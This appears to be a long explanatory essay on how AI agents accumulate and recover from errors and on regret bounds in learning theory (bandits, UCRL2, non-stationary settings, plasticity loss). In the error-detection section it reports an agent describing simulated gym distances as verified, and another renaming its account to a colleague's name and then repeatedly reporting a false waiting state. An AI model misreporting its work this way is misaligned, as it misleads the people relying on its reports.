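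Coding agents provide some evidence on how often changes cause new problems. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, gave seven language models series of three or more related bugs from real software projects. Averaged over models and set-ups, the agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs were in place, but only 36.5 percent when they built on their own earlier work. In one case, an agent rewrote three unrelated files, and all eight tests for a later bug failed. In another, an agent changed only two of the five files that the developers' fix had changed, which made a later test fail.

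The drop combines errors the agents introduced with bugs they failed to fix. Cuadron and Gupta counted new breakages separately. They gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source projects, and ran hidden tests after each request. Depending on the model, the agent broke something that had previously worked in 23 to 43 percent of chains. If breakages were independent, 1.3 to 2.8 percent of requests caused one. This suggests a value of r far below 1, although the requests covered changes of all kinds, and the tests could catch only the faults they were designed to detect.

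### Recovery within a single task

An agent working on a long task has many chances to repair its errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs, in which agents browsed websites, edited documents and spreadsheets, or combined several applications. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52 percent, without outside help. Recovery usually took two or three steps, but one took 78. On one set of computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46 percent of its errors, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66 percent.

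After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 56.8 percent of the later errors in the same run. They recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type and 47.5 percent of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that an agent can reuse a correction that has just worked.

But the same pattern could arise without any learning. Suppose agents recover from typing errors and planning errors at fixed rates of 90 percent and 10 percent, and the two types are equally common. If an agent has just recovered from an error, it was probably a typing error, so the agent will recover from the next error of the same type 82 percent of the time. The 76.0 percent also comes from 200 pairs of similar errors in which the agent recovered from the first error and then made another of the same type, so recovering from an error doesn't always prevent a repeat.

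Recovering from only some errors seems to help little. Among 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed the task in 60.0 percent of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0 percent where they recovered from some, and 20.6 percent where they recovered from none. The higher completion rate with full recovery may be partly because agents are more likely both to recover from errors and to complete the task when it is easy. Full recovery also becomes less likely as errors accumulate. If an agent has a 55 percent chance of recovering from each error, and the errors are independent, it recovers from all of three errors only about one time in six.

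A failed action can do harm even if it changes nothing in the environment, because a language-model agent bases every new decision on its *context*, the record of its past actions and their results. In *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, attempted simulated household tasks. It succeeded in 40.1 percent of runs with no failures in the context, and in 6.7 percent of runs where failed actions and error messages made up at least 40 percent of the context.

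Hard tasks could explain most of that gap, since they cause both more errors and less success. To test this, the researchers paused runs partway through and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages, without changing the simulated house or the number of actions left. For comparison, they inserted equally long neutral text at the same points. The failures lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points, which was 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral text did. This extra effect is much smaller than the 33-point gap between the unmodified runs.

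The inserted failures were invalid actions, so they probably taught the agent little, and a more informative failure might be worth keeping. However, deleting one of the agent's own failures from the context raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points. Some of this gain may come from the shorter text. Keeping a short note of what went wrong might work better than keeping the full record, but whether such notes help the agent in later tasks is a separate question.

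### Errors that nobody notices

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that someone notices every failure immediately, while Yang and colleagues' f combines noticing an error with repairing it. Separating detection from repair shows how much depends on detection.

Suppose an agent reviews each of its answers and replaces every answer it flags with a fresh attempt, which is right with probability s. If it flags a share h of the wrong answers and a share m of the right ones, then f = hs and 1 − k = m(1 − s). Putting these into the formula for a* gives the long-run odds of a right answer:

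a* / (1 − a*) = (h / m) × s / (1 − s)

If the agent flags right and wrong answers equally often (h/m = 1), its accuracy settles at s, the accuracy of a single fresh attempt. With s = 0.8, a reviewer that flags 90 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones raises accuracy to 97 percent. One that flags 55 percent of wrong answers and 45 percent of right ones raises it only to 83 percent.

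Current coding agents are closer to the weaker reviewer. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge finished code, half of it right and half wrong, and the models were correct 53 percent of the time. Seven of them accepted between 77 and 95 percent of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, but rejected between 41 and 58 percent of the right code.

Agents can also write tests for their own code, but a test reveals only the faults it covers. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a change that passed the tests for its own task and for the next one, but left some names undefined elsewhere in the program. During later work on the program, 8 of 10 tests failed because of those names, in code unrelated to the task at hand.

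An unnoticed fault acts like an error floor. If it causes one failure in every 1,000 steps and nobody traces it, it causes 1,000 failures in a million steps. If each successful step gains 1 and each failure loses 9, the fault lowers the average reward by 0.01 per step, but a good agent still gains on average.

Such faults are dangerous because they accumulate. Suppose an agent adds an unnoticed fault every 100 steps, and each one raises its error rate by 0.1 percentage points. The error rate reaches the break-even level of 10 percent after 10,000 steps, when the total reward is about 5,000. After that, the agent loses more than it gains, and the total falls to zero by step 20,000 and keeps falling. An observer who stopped watching at step 10,000 would have seen only the rise.

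Errors began to accumulate in this way in the 20-request chains. Nobody told the agents whether the hidden tests had passed, and each new request built on whatever code the agent had left behind. On average, the agents completed 95 percent of requests taken one at a time and 51 percent of whole chains. Twenty independent requests at 95 percent would all succeed only 36 percent of the time, so this drop alone doesn't prove that mistakes cause further mistakes. Better evidence is that, given the same request, agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code that contained an unnoticed mistake than on the developers' own code. Without help, they eventually repaired only 14 to 33 percent of the tests that had started to fail.

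After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and let it attempt one repair. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51 to 59 percent, but it also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke something by 3 to 9 percentage points. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of the message without that detail.

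False alarms did little damage. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, it still passed its tests after about 98 percent of the needless repair rounds. In the earlier model, k was about 0.98 for these agents, so their main weakness was failing to find and fix errors rather than spoiling correct work.

Agents sometimes have evidence of an error and don't act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. The error typically entered 18 percent of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of these runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but didn't change what they were doing.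 One agent, for example, noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem returned in another form. Because all 95 runs failed, the sample excludes cases where a correction led to success and can't show how often corrections work. People also haven't fully checked the error tracing, although in 59 percent of the runs where human labellers had marked a decisive mistake, the tracing came within one step of it.

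An agent's error can persist for the rest of a run. In the main example used by Wang, Wen and colleagues, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory to an earlier point wouldn't have changed the account name back, and some effects on the outside world can't be undone at all. Even when the damage is confined to the agent's own state, a reset often doesn't fix the problem. The researchers judged that a reset would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and the agent would have repeated it after the reset.

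## Learning by trial where every mistake can be undone

An agent can also keep making mistakes without noticing them. Suppose a program places each order with one of two suppliers, and earns 1 if the delivery is on time and 0 if it is late. One supplier is on time for 60 percent of orders and the other for 50 percent, but the program doesn't know this. A late delivery doesn't show that the program chose the wrong supplier, because it never finds out whether the other one would have been on time. To compare them, it has to order from both, and each order with the worse supplier earns 0.1 less on average than an order with the better one.

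### The bandit problem

This is a multi-armed bandit, the simplest model of learning by trial. It is named after an imaginary slot machine with several arms, though Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, considered clinical trials a more worthy example, with treatments as the arms. For each inferior option, the expected number of times the agent chooses it is multiplied by the gap between its average reward and the best option's average reward. The sum of these products is the agent's expected regret. For the two suppliers, it is 0.1 times the expected number of orders that go to the worse one.

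Most of this regret arises because the program sees only one result at a time. If it could see how both suppliers would have handled every order, it could choose the one with the better record. The chance that the worse supplier leads after n orders is at most e^(−0.005n), so on average the program would choose wrongly at most about 200 times, however long it ran, and its regret would never exceed about 20. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) proved in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* that an agent that learns only from its own results can have no such limit, even if it knows that its environment is one of two possibilities.

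### Why the best-looking option isn't enough

The *greedy algorithm* tries each supplier once and then always uses the one with the better average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better supplier's first delivery is late and the worse one's is on time. The better supplier then has an average of 0, and the worse one's average can never fall that low because it has already made one delivery on time, so the program never orders from the better supplier again. Over a million orders, such a run gets about 100,000 fewer on-time deliveries than if it had always used the better supplier. Averaged over all runs, this failure alone produces a regret of 0.02 per order, so total regret grows linearly with the number of orders.

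Lengthening the trial period can reduce the risk of abandoning the better supplier only slowly. With ten results from each supplier, the chance that all ten from the better one are late is only about 1 in 10,000, but a less extreme run of bad results can also put the agent off for good. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved in *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) that with n initial results per option, the chance of never choosing the better one again falls no faster than about 1/√n, as long as the gap between the options is small compared with 1/√n.

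Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when the greedy algorithm gets stuck on an inferior option, for agents that know something about how the rewards of different options are related. It can get stuck if there is a *decoy*, a false theory that gives some inferior option its true reward but wrongly ranks it best. For example, suppose the suppliers' true rates are 50 and 60 percent, but the program believes they are 50 and 40 percent. It always orders from the 50 percent supplier, whose results match its belief, so it never learns that the other supplier is better. If there is no decoy, the greedy algorithm's regret is at most logarithmic. There is no decoy for a program that knows the two rates add up to 110 percent, because a rate of 50 percent for one supplier implies 60 percent for the other.

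The greedy algorithm can also do well when there are very many options. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) attributes this to "free" exploration, which happens without the agent trying to explore. With only a few options, the agent needs to deliberately return to ones that look bad.

A program that gets stuck can still accumulate unbounded benefit. The one that always uses the worse supplier still earns 0.5 per order. But if each order costs 0.55, the better supplier brings a profit of 0.05 and the worse one a loss of 0.05. Over a million orders, the stuck program then loses about 50,000 when it could have gained about 50,000.

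### Upper confidence bounds

One remedy is to give each option credit for what the agent doesn't yet know about it. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simple algorithm of this kind, UCB1, for rewards between 0 and 1:

1. Try every option once.
2. Give each option a score equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of steps so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried this option.
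3. Choose the option with the highest score, observe the reward, and repeat from step 2.

The score is an *upper confidence bound*, a value that the option's true average is unlikely to exceed. The bonus shrinks each time the agent tries the option and grows slowly while the agent tries others.

This lets the program recover from its unlucky start. Suppose the better supplier was late on its first order and the worse one was on time. Even if the worse supplier is then on time every time, the better one has the higher score after six orders, 1.89 against 1.85, so it receives the seventh.

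The same formula limits how often the program chooses the worse supplier. Once that supplier has received 8 ln T / gap² orders, its bonus is at most half the gap. If its observed average is also no more than one bonus above its true rate, its score can't exceed the better supplier's true rate. The better supplier's score is almost always higher than that, so the program stops choosing the worse one until its bonus has grown again. Auer and colleagues use this to prove that, for two options, the expected regret is at most 8 ln T / gap, plus less than 5 times the gap. For a million orders and a gap of 0.1, that is about 1,106. If each order costs 0.55, the program's expected profit is at least about 48,800.

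The logarithm in the bonus is essential. Banihashem and colleagues considered agents whose bonus is √(η/n), where η doesn't grow with the number of steps. A larger η makes such an agent less likely to give up on the best option, but the probability never reaches zero, so its regret remains linear. A cautious agent, which subtracts the bonus and so prefers options it knows well, gets stuck about as easily as a greedy one.

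The program can also choose at random now and then. If it picks a supplier at random for 10 percent of its orders, half of those go to the worse one, and it loses an average of 0.005 per order forever. Auer and colleagues proved that regret grows only logarithmically if the share of random choices falls as 1/t, but setting that rate requires knowing a lower bound on the gap between the suppliers. In their experiments, this method usually beat the alternatives when they tuned it well, but its performance deteriorated quickly with poor tuning.

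### The least that any learner must lose

No algorithm can avoid logarithmic regret without extra knowledge. Lai and Robbins considered learners that do well on every problem in a class, in the sense that their regret always grows more slowly than any power of T. This excludes a program that always uses the first supplier, which has no regret when that supplier happens to be the best. They proved that, in the long run, any such learner must choose each inferior option at least ln T / I times on average, where I measures how quickly its results reveal that it is inferior. If the inferior option pays off with probability p and the best one with probability q, then

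I = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, I is about 0.0204, so the program must place about 49 ln T orders with the worse supplier. At 0.1 per order, its unavoidable regret is about 4.9 ln T. Over a million orders, this is about 677 orders and 68 units, compared with about 600,000 units earned. The theorem concerns the limit of large T, so 68 is a rough guide to the loss, not a strict minimum. A second million orders adds only 3.4 units to the unavoidable regret and about 600,000 to the earnings.

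To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose the program gives up on the worse supplier after 300 orders. By then, the results are typically about 450 times more likely if the supplier's rate is 50 percent than if it is 60 percent. But if the supplier's true rate were slightly above 60 percent, making it the better one, equally discouraging results would still occur in about one run in 450. In those runs the program would abandon the better supplier forever, so its expected regret would grow linearly with T. To prevent that, the program has to reduce the chance of this error to about 1 in T, which takes ln T / I orders.

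UCB1's guarantee of 1,106 is about 16 times the minimum. Lai and Robbins constructed algorithms that reach the minimum in the limit, and a more complicated algorithm by Auer and colleagues comes close to it. But algorithms this close to the minimum carry a risk that Fan and Glynn identified, which is that in rare runs an unlucky start leads to enormous regret.

### A fixed problem and the worst problem

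Many papers give regret bounds proportional to √T. These grow much faster than a logarithm because they cover every possible gap, including the one that makes regret largest at the chosen T. A logarithmic bound describes how regret grows on one fixed problem, and it contains that problem's gap, which the agent doesn't know.

The table shows UCB1's position after a million steps with two options, leaving out the small constant term.

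| Gap between the options | Loss from always choosing the worse one | UCB1's logarithmic bound | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1,105 | 1,105 |
| 0.0105 | 10,500 | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 110,500 | 1,000 |

A gap does little harm if it is large, because the agent discovers it quickly, or if it is tiny, because choosing wrongly hardly matters. The worst gap lies in between, and it shrinks as T grows. At that gap the bound is √(8T ln T), so running four times as long slightly more than doubles it. Banihashem and colleagues note that every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order √T, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

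On any single problem, UCB1's regret eventually grows logarithmically. The √T bound is useful when one must state a maximum loss before knowing anything about the gap. Both bounds are sublinear, so they imply the same answer to whether the total benefit grows without limit.

### When regret stays finite

Total regret can stay finite if the agent can recognise the best option from that option's own results. Suppose the program knows that the better supplier's rate is 60 percent and the other's is 50 percent, but not which is which. Bubeck and colleagues analysed a simple rule: the program uses the supplier with the better record as long as that record is above 55 percent, and otherwise places one order with each. If the program settles on the worse supplier, that supplier's record drifts down towards 50 percent and triggers a new comparison, but if it settles on the better one, it soon has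 no reason to check the other again. Its expected regret never exceeds gap + 16/gap, or about 160 for a gap of 0.1, however many orders it places.

If a program is given only the gap between two suppliers' on-time rates, its regret grows logarithmically in the worst case. When the gap is 10 points and one supplier delivers on time 60 percent of the time, the other's rate could be 50 or 70 percent, so the program has to keep checking. If it is given only the best rate, its regret can stay finite, but the limit rises faster than 1/gap as the gap shrinks.

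Having a finite list of possible environments can also help an agent. *Bounded Regret for Finitely Parameterized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) gives an algorithm for this case. The agent's regret either stays bounded or grows logarithmically, depending on the list and on which environment is the real one.

### From bandits to states: UCRL2

A bad choice in a bandit has no effect on the next step, but in a Markov decision process it can leave the agent in a bad state. If a program that manages a warehouse orders far too much stock, the excess may sit there for weeks, and every decision the program makes in that time starts from an overfull warehouse.

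Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extended upper confidence bounds to this setting with an algorithm called UCRL2. The agent knows how many states and actions there are, but not the rewards or the probabilities of moving between states. It works in episodes:

1. From all its experience so far, it estimates the average reward of each action in each state and the probability of each next state.
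2. It collects all the *plausible models*, which are the MDPs whose rewards and probabilities lie within a margin of error around these estimates. For each state and action, the margin shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.
3. Among all plausible models, it finds one in which the best achievable average reward is (almost) the highest, together with a policy that achieves it.
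4. It follows this policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. Then it starts a new episode at step 1.

Step 3 protects the agent from decoys. If the real environment is among the plausible ones, the model the agent chooses predicts a reward at least about as high as the best the real environment allows. A policy that earns what the model predicts is therefore nearly optimal. If the policy earns less, the agent collects data about the actions on which the model was too optimistic, which eventually rule the model out.

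Step 4 keeps the agent from changing its plans too often. A new policy may favour a different part of the environment, and the agent loses time getting there. Because each episode has to double some count, the number of episodes grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

### The price of undoing a mistake

The travelling time also makes an MDP harder to learn than a bandit. Jaksch and colleagues measure it by the *diameter* D, which is the average time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that time is longest. If the slowest such trip is from an overfull warehouse to an empty one, and the fastest policy takes 20 days on average, D is 20. With finitely many states, an environment is recoverable exactly when D is finite.

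D limits how much harm one mistake can do. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that has slipped from a good state into a bad one can return in at most D steps on average and then act as it would have from the good state. It misses at most 1 in reward per step while returning, so being in the bad state instead of the good one lowers its total expected reward by at most D. In the warehouse, a disastrous order loses at most about 20 times the best daily profit.

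For S states, A actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1, Jaksch and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret after T steps is at most

34 × D × S × √(A T ln(T/δ))

This is a worst-case bound. On one fixed MDP, UCRL2's expected regret grows only logarithmically, as in a bandit, but it includes a factor of D² divided by the gap between the best and second-best policies.

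They also proved a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is an environment with diameter D in which the expected regret is at least 0.015 × √(D S A T), provided that S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 times the base-A logarithm of S, and T is at least DSA. Their example has many pairs of states, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. In the states without reward, every action has a small chance, 4/D, of leading to the rewarding state, except for one action in the whole environment that has a slightly better chance. To find it, the agent has to compare many actions that nearly always fail. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) raised the constant from 0.015 to 0.020 for moderately large environments, and to 0.029 under stricter conditions.

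The upper bound is far above the lower bound in practice. With 10 states, 10 actions, D = 20 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound after a million steps is about 670 and the upper bound is about 92 million. An agent that can earn at most 1 per step can't have a regret larger than the number of steps, and the upper bound stays above that limit until about step 13 billion.

Later algorithms have closed most of the gap. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, review algorithms whose regret for large T matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. They calculate that the best earlier algorithm that was practical to compute and needed no advance knowledge reaches this rate only after a number of steps proportional to S⁴⁰A²⁰, multiplied by a factor that depends on the environment's structure. With 10 states and 10 actions, S⁴⁰A²⁰ is 10⁶⁰.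 Their own algorithm needs at most on the order of D²S³A steps, or about 4 million in the example, ignoring constants and logarithms. When every action has a certain outcome, the new algorithm's regret is nearly constant, growing at most as a power of log T.

As D grows, these guarantees weaken and finally disappear, because a mistake that takes as long to undo as the agent runs is practically permanent. Jaksch and colleagues' lower bound applies from T = DSA onwards, where it equals 1.5 percent of T. With 10 states and 10 actions, an environment with D = 10,000 can force a regret of 15,000 in a million steps, and one with D = 1,000,000 can force a regret of 1.5 million in 100 million steps. If D can be arbitrarily large, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret across all recoverable environments at once.

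If D is infinite, the bounds guarantee nothing. UCRL2 can then fail just because there is a state that no policy can reach. Jaksch and colleagues explain that it keeps assigning this state the maximum reward and every other state a tiny chance of leading there, so it may never settle on the best policy. Traps are worse, because an agent that tries everything will eventually enter one.

Resets can make D small. If an operator or the agent itself can restore the starting state within one day, D is at most one day plus the longest time it takes to get from the starting state to any other state. A good backup therefore improves the guarantee even if the agent's learning algorithm stays the same.

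### What the guarantees prove about benefit

UCRL2's guarantee depends on several assumptions about the environment:

- **Rewards are bounded.** The regret bound is proportional to the range of possible rewards, so an agent that can gain 1 or lose 9 has a bound 10 times as large as one whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. If losses have no limit, there is no bound.
- **Every mistake is reversible.** D must be finite, or resets must make it so. Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory makes some assumption of this kind.
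- **The environment stays the same.** Old data must remain valid, because the agent's estimates average over everything it has seen.
- **The environment is finite and visible.** There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent always sees which state it is in and what reward it received.

Under these conditions, the accounting identity gives a minimum for the agent's cumulative reward. If ρ is the best achievable average reward and the rewards span a range of 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

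cumulative reward after T steps ≥ ρT − 34 × D × S × √(A T ln(T/δ))

If ρ is positive, the right-hand side eventually rises without limit, however bad the agent's early mistakes were. The agent doesn't need ρ or D as inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds at every step of a single run simultaneously, so it applies to one deployed agent and not only to an average over many. Around step one trillion, lowering δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million raises the regret bound by only about 13 percent.

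If ρ is negative, the total still falls without limit, as it did for the agent with two losing slot machines. Even if ρ is positive, the guaranteed gain may come very late. Suppose rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5, ρ is 0.1, and S, A, D and δ are the same as before. UCRL2's bound then guarantees a positive total only after about 1.5 trillion steps. The bound is so pessimistic that the actual total could turn positive much sooner. The number of steps before the guarantee applies is roughly proportional to D², so halving the time needed to undo the worst mistake cuts that number to about a quarter.

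## Learning in a world that keeps changing

UCB1 and UCRL2 work only if old results remain valid. Suppose a program has placed 10,000 orders with one supplier, which delivered 60 percent of them on time, and a second supplier is known to deliver 50 percent on time. Then the first supplier's rate drops to 40 percent. If the program compares all-time averages, it takes another 10,000 orders for the first supplier's average to fall to 50 percent, and the program loses an average of 0.1 on-time deliveries on each of them. A longer record would delay the switch further.

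### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

In a changing environment, even the best fixed choice can be a poor standard of comparison. Suppose one supplier delivers 60 percent of orders on time, another delivers 40 percent, and they swap rates every year. Each averages 50 percent in the long run. A program that also averages 50 percent has no regret against the best fixed supplier, but it averages 10 fewer on-time deliveries per 100 orders than a buyer who always uses whichever supplier is better that year.

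*Dynamic regret* compares the agent with this buyer. It is the cumulative reward from choosing the option with the highest expected reward at every step, minus the agent's own cumulative reward. The accounting identity still holds if those choices are used as the comparison policy.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, use a *variation budget* V to limit how much a bandit can change. They take the largest change in any option's expected reward at each step, and the sum of these changes may not exceed V. A supplier whose rate falls from 60 to 40 percent adds 0.2 to this sum, whether the rate falls overnight or over a year.

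They proved that for K options and T steps, the lowest worst-case dynamic regret that any agent can guarantee is of order

(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of K. Leaving out K and constants, the argument that no agent can do better goes like this:

1. Divide the T steps into blocks of B steps. In each block, one option, chosen at random, is better than the others by about 1/√B.
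2. Detecting such a small gap takes about B steps, so the agent can't reliably find the better option before the block ends. It loses about B × 1/√B = √B per block, or T/√B in total.
3. Each new block uses about 1/√B of the variation budget. There are T/B blocks, so the total variation is T/B^(3/2). This equals V if B = (T/V)^(2/3).
4. With blocks of this length, the total loss T/√B is V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

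With a million steps and V = 1, this gives a regret of about 10,000, compared with about 1,000 for the √T bound in an unchanging environment. With V = 8, the regret is about 20,000.

Besbes and colleagues' algorithm restarts after each block of steps, discarding everything it has learned. Longer blocks give it more data, but more of the data is out of date. For a million steps, the best block length is about 10,000 steps if V = 1 and 2,500 if V = 8. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, showed that upper-confidence-bound algorithms also achieve the best possible order of regret if they restart periodically, use only a sliding window of recent results, or give older results less weight.

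As long as V stays fixed or grows more slowly than T, regret is sublinear. But if the environment changes at a constant rate v per step, V is vT and the formula becomes v^(1/3) × T, so no agent can guarantee sublinear regret. At v = 0.001, the loss is about 0.1 per step, ignoring constants. Because of the cube root, cutting v to an eighth only halves this loss.

### What the 2026 results add

Besbes and colleagues need V to choose the block length, but an agent rarely knows in advance how much its environment will change. In *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits*, Rumi, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2026) removed a similar requirement for a different kind of bandit. In their setting, the agent chooses d numbers at each step, and its loss is a weighted sum of them with hidden weights that can change. If the comparison policy switches its choice S times, their algorithm's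 regret is of order √(d(1 + S)T), up to logarithmic factors, even though the agent doesn't know S. This is sublinear if switches become rarer over time, but linear if they occur in a fixed share of steps.

Interval regret compares an agent, on each stretch of time, with the best fixed choice for that stretch. Researchers had conjectured that an agent with the best possible interval regret automatically has the best possible dynamic regret. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) disproved this in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* by constructing counterexamples. They showed how to modify the learning problem so that an algorithm for interval regret also achieves the best possible dynamic regret.

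Less noise also helps. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) studies bounds that depend on the amount of noise, including the case with none. Without noise, a single trial shows what an option is currently worth, so an agent that retries every option about once every √(T/V) steps has regret of order √(VT). For a million steps and V = 1, that is about 1,000 instead of 10,000. At a constant rate of change v, however, the regret is of order √v × T, which still grows linearly with T.

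### Steady errors and steady gains

Benefit can grow without bound even when regret grows linearly. Suppose a program labels payments as honest or fraudulent and learns the right answer after each one, while fraudsters keep changing their methods. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies this kind of problem, in which the correct rule can change at every step but each new rule disagrees with the previous one on at most a fraction Δ of cases.

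A simple learner chooses the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the last m examples. Increasing m adds error from outdated examples, up to mΔ if the correct rule changes by at most Δ between examples. But it reduces the error from having too few examples, which is about d/m, where d is the VC dimension of the set of possible rules. The two errors are equal when m is √(d/Δ), and the error rate is then of order √(dΔ). For some common sets of rules, such as those that separate two classes with a straight boundary, no learner can guarantee a lower order.

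Suppose the program's error rate is exactly √(dΔ), with d = 10, and each correct label gains 1 while each error loses 9. The rate of change then determines whether the program gains or loses in the long run:

| Share of cases affected by each change (Δ) | Long-run error rate | Average reward per step | Total after a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 5% | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
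| 0.00225 | 15% | −0.5 | −500,000 |

In the first row, the program makes mistakes forever at a steady rate, and its total still grows without limit. In the last row, the same program's losses grow without limit because the fraudsters change their methods nine times as fast. The program breaks even when Δ equals the square of the break-even error rate, divided by d. If each error lost 99 instead of 9, the break-even error rate would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the program could tolerate only a hundredth as much change.

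The program doesn't need to be given Δ. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang give an algorithm that chooses its own window, using the longest recent stretch of examples that some rule fits with few mistakes. If the total change grows more slowly than T, so does the algorithm's expected number of mistakes. They also prove that, for straight boundaries in two dimensions, no algorithm can guarantee this when the total change grows as fast as T. In their proof, a coin toss at each step decides whether the boundary rotates, and no learner can predict the toss.

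Change that follows a pattern does less harm. If a supplier is always late in December, a program that takes the month into account can learn this once and keep using it.

In a changing environment, how fast an agent learns affects its long-run average reward as well as the reward it loses early on. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between two coins with unknown biases, each of which may be replaced by a new coin at any step. A slow learner has less time to benefit from what it learns before the next replacement, so its average reward is permanently lower.

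### Limits inside the agent

An agent can face the same problem in a fixed environment if its memory is too small. Kumar and colleagues define continual learning as maximising average reward under a limit on computation per step. In one of their examples, an agent predicts a sequence of zeros and ones in which each digit differs from the previous one with a fixed but unknown probability p. An agent with enough memory can estimate p and predict a change if p is above one half. An agent with one bit of memory can store only the last digit, so it has to rely on what its designer believed about p.

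Suppose the designer considered p = 0.9 and p = 0.2 equally likely. The average is 0.55, so the one-bit agent always predicts a change. If p is actually 0.2, the agent is right 20 percent of the time, while an agent that had learned p would be right 80 percent of the time. The one-bit agent's regret therefore grows by an average of 0.6 per step forever, even though p stays fixed.

Kumar and colleagues divide the error caused by limited memory into two parts. Forgetting is the loss of information that would have been useful later, and *implasticity* is the failure to take in useful new information. Reducing one often increases the other. For example, an agent might estimate a drifting quantity by moving its estimate part of the way towards each new observation. If it makes smaller moves, it keeps more old information but takes in less of the new.

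Forgetting a correction does no harm if the situation never comes back. Kumar and colleagues trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels and labels in a new way. Only the first task returned. An agent that could store 1,000 past examples forgot the other tasks much faster than one that could store a million, but the two had similar average accuracy on the examples as they arrived.

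An agent can do well even if it forgets things it will need again, provided it relearns them quickly. Another agent in the same experiments erased its memory and its network after every task. This clearly lowered its average accuracy when tasks lasted 2,000 steps, but only slightly when they lasted 20,000. If relearning a task takes 100 mistakes, the error rate is 5 percent for tasks of 2,000 steps and 0.5 percent for tasks of 20,000. For tasks of 500 steps it is 20 percent, so if each correct answer gains 1 and each mistake loses 9, the agent would lose an average of 1 per step.

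When Kumar and colleagues made the networks very small, the agent that erased everything did better than the agent that kept its network. The second agent's accuracy declined over time because it was becoming less able to learn.

### Losing the ability to learn

Researchers call this decline *loss of plasticity*. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, Nature, 2024) demonstrated it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on reinforcement-learning problems. Deep networks that kept training with standard methods gradually got worse at learning, until they learned no better than a shallow network. The result held across many variations of the network and the learning algorithm.

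Larger networks seem to delay the problem without preventing it. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports experiments on language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, trained on a series of languages and tested on how well they could then learn Vietnamese. Models of all sizes eventually lost plasticity. The loss began later in larger models, but doubling the size less than doubled the time before it began. Plasticity also declined when the mix of languages stayed the same throughout training. The experiments can't show whether the trend continues in the leading models of 2026, which are far larger.

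Loss of plasticity is especially harmful when the environment keeps changing. Suppose the fraud program with the 5 percent error rate stops learning after a million steps, when its total is 500,000. If every further change in the environment makes its rule more wrong, its error rate passes the break-even level of 10 percent within 200 steps and reaches 50 percent after 1,800. If it stays there, the program loses 4 per step, and its total falls to zero about 126,000 steps after it stopped learning.

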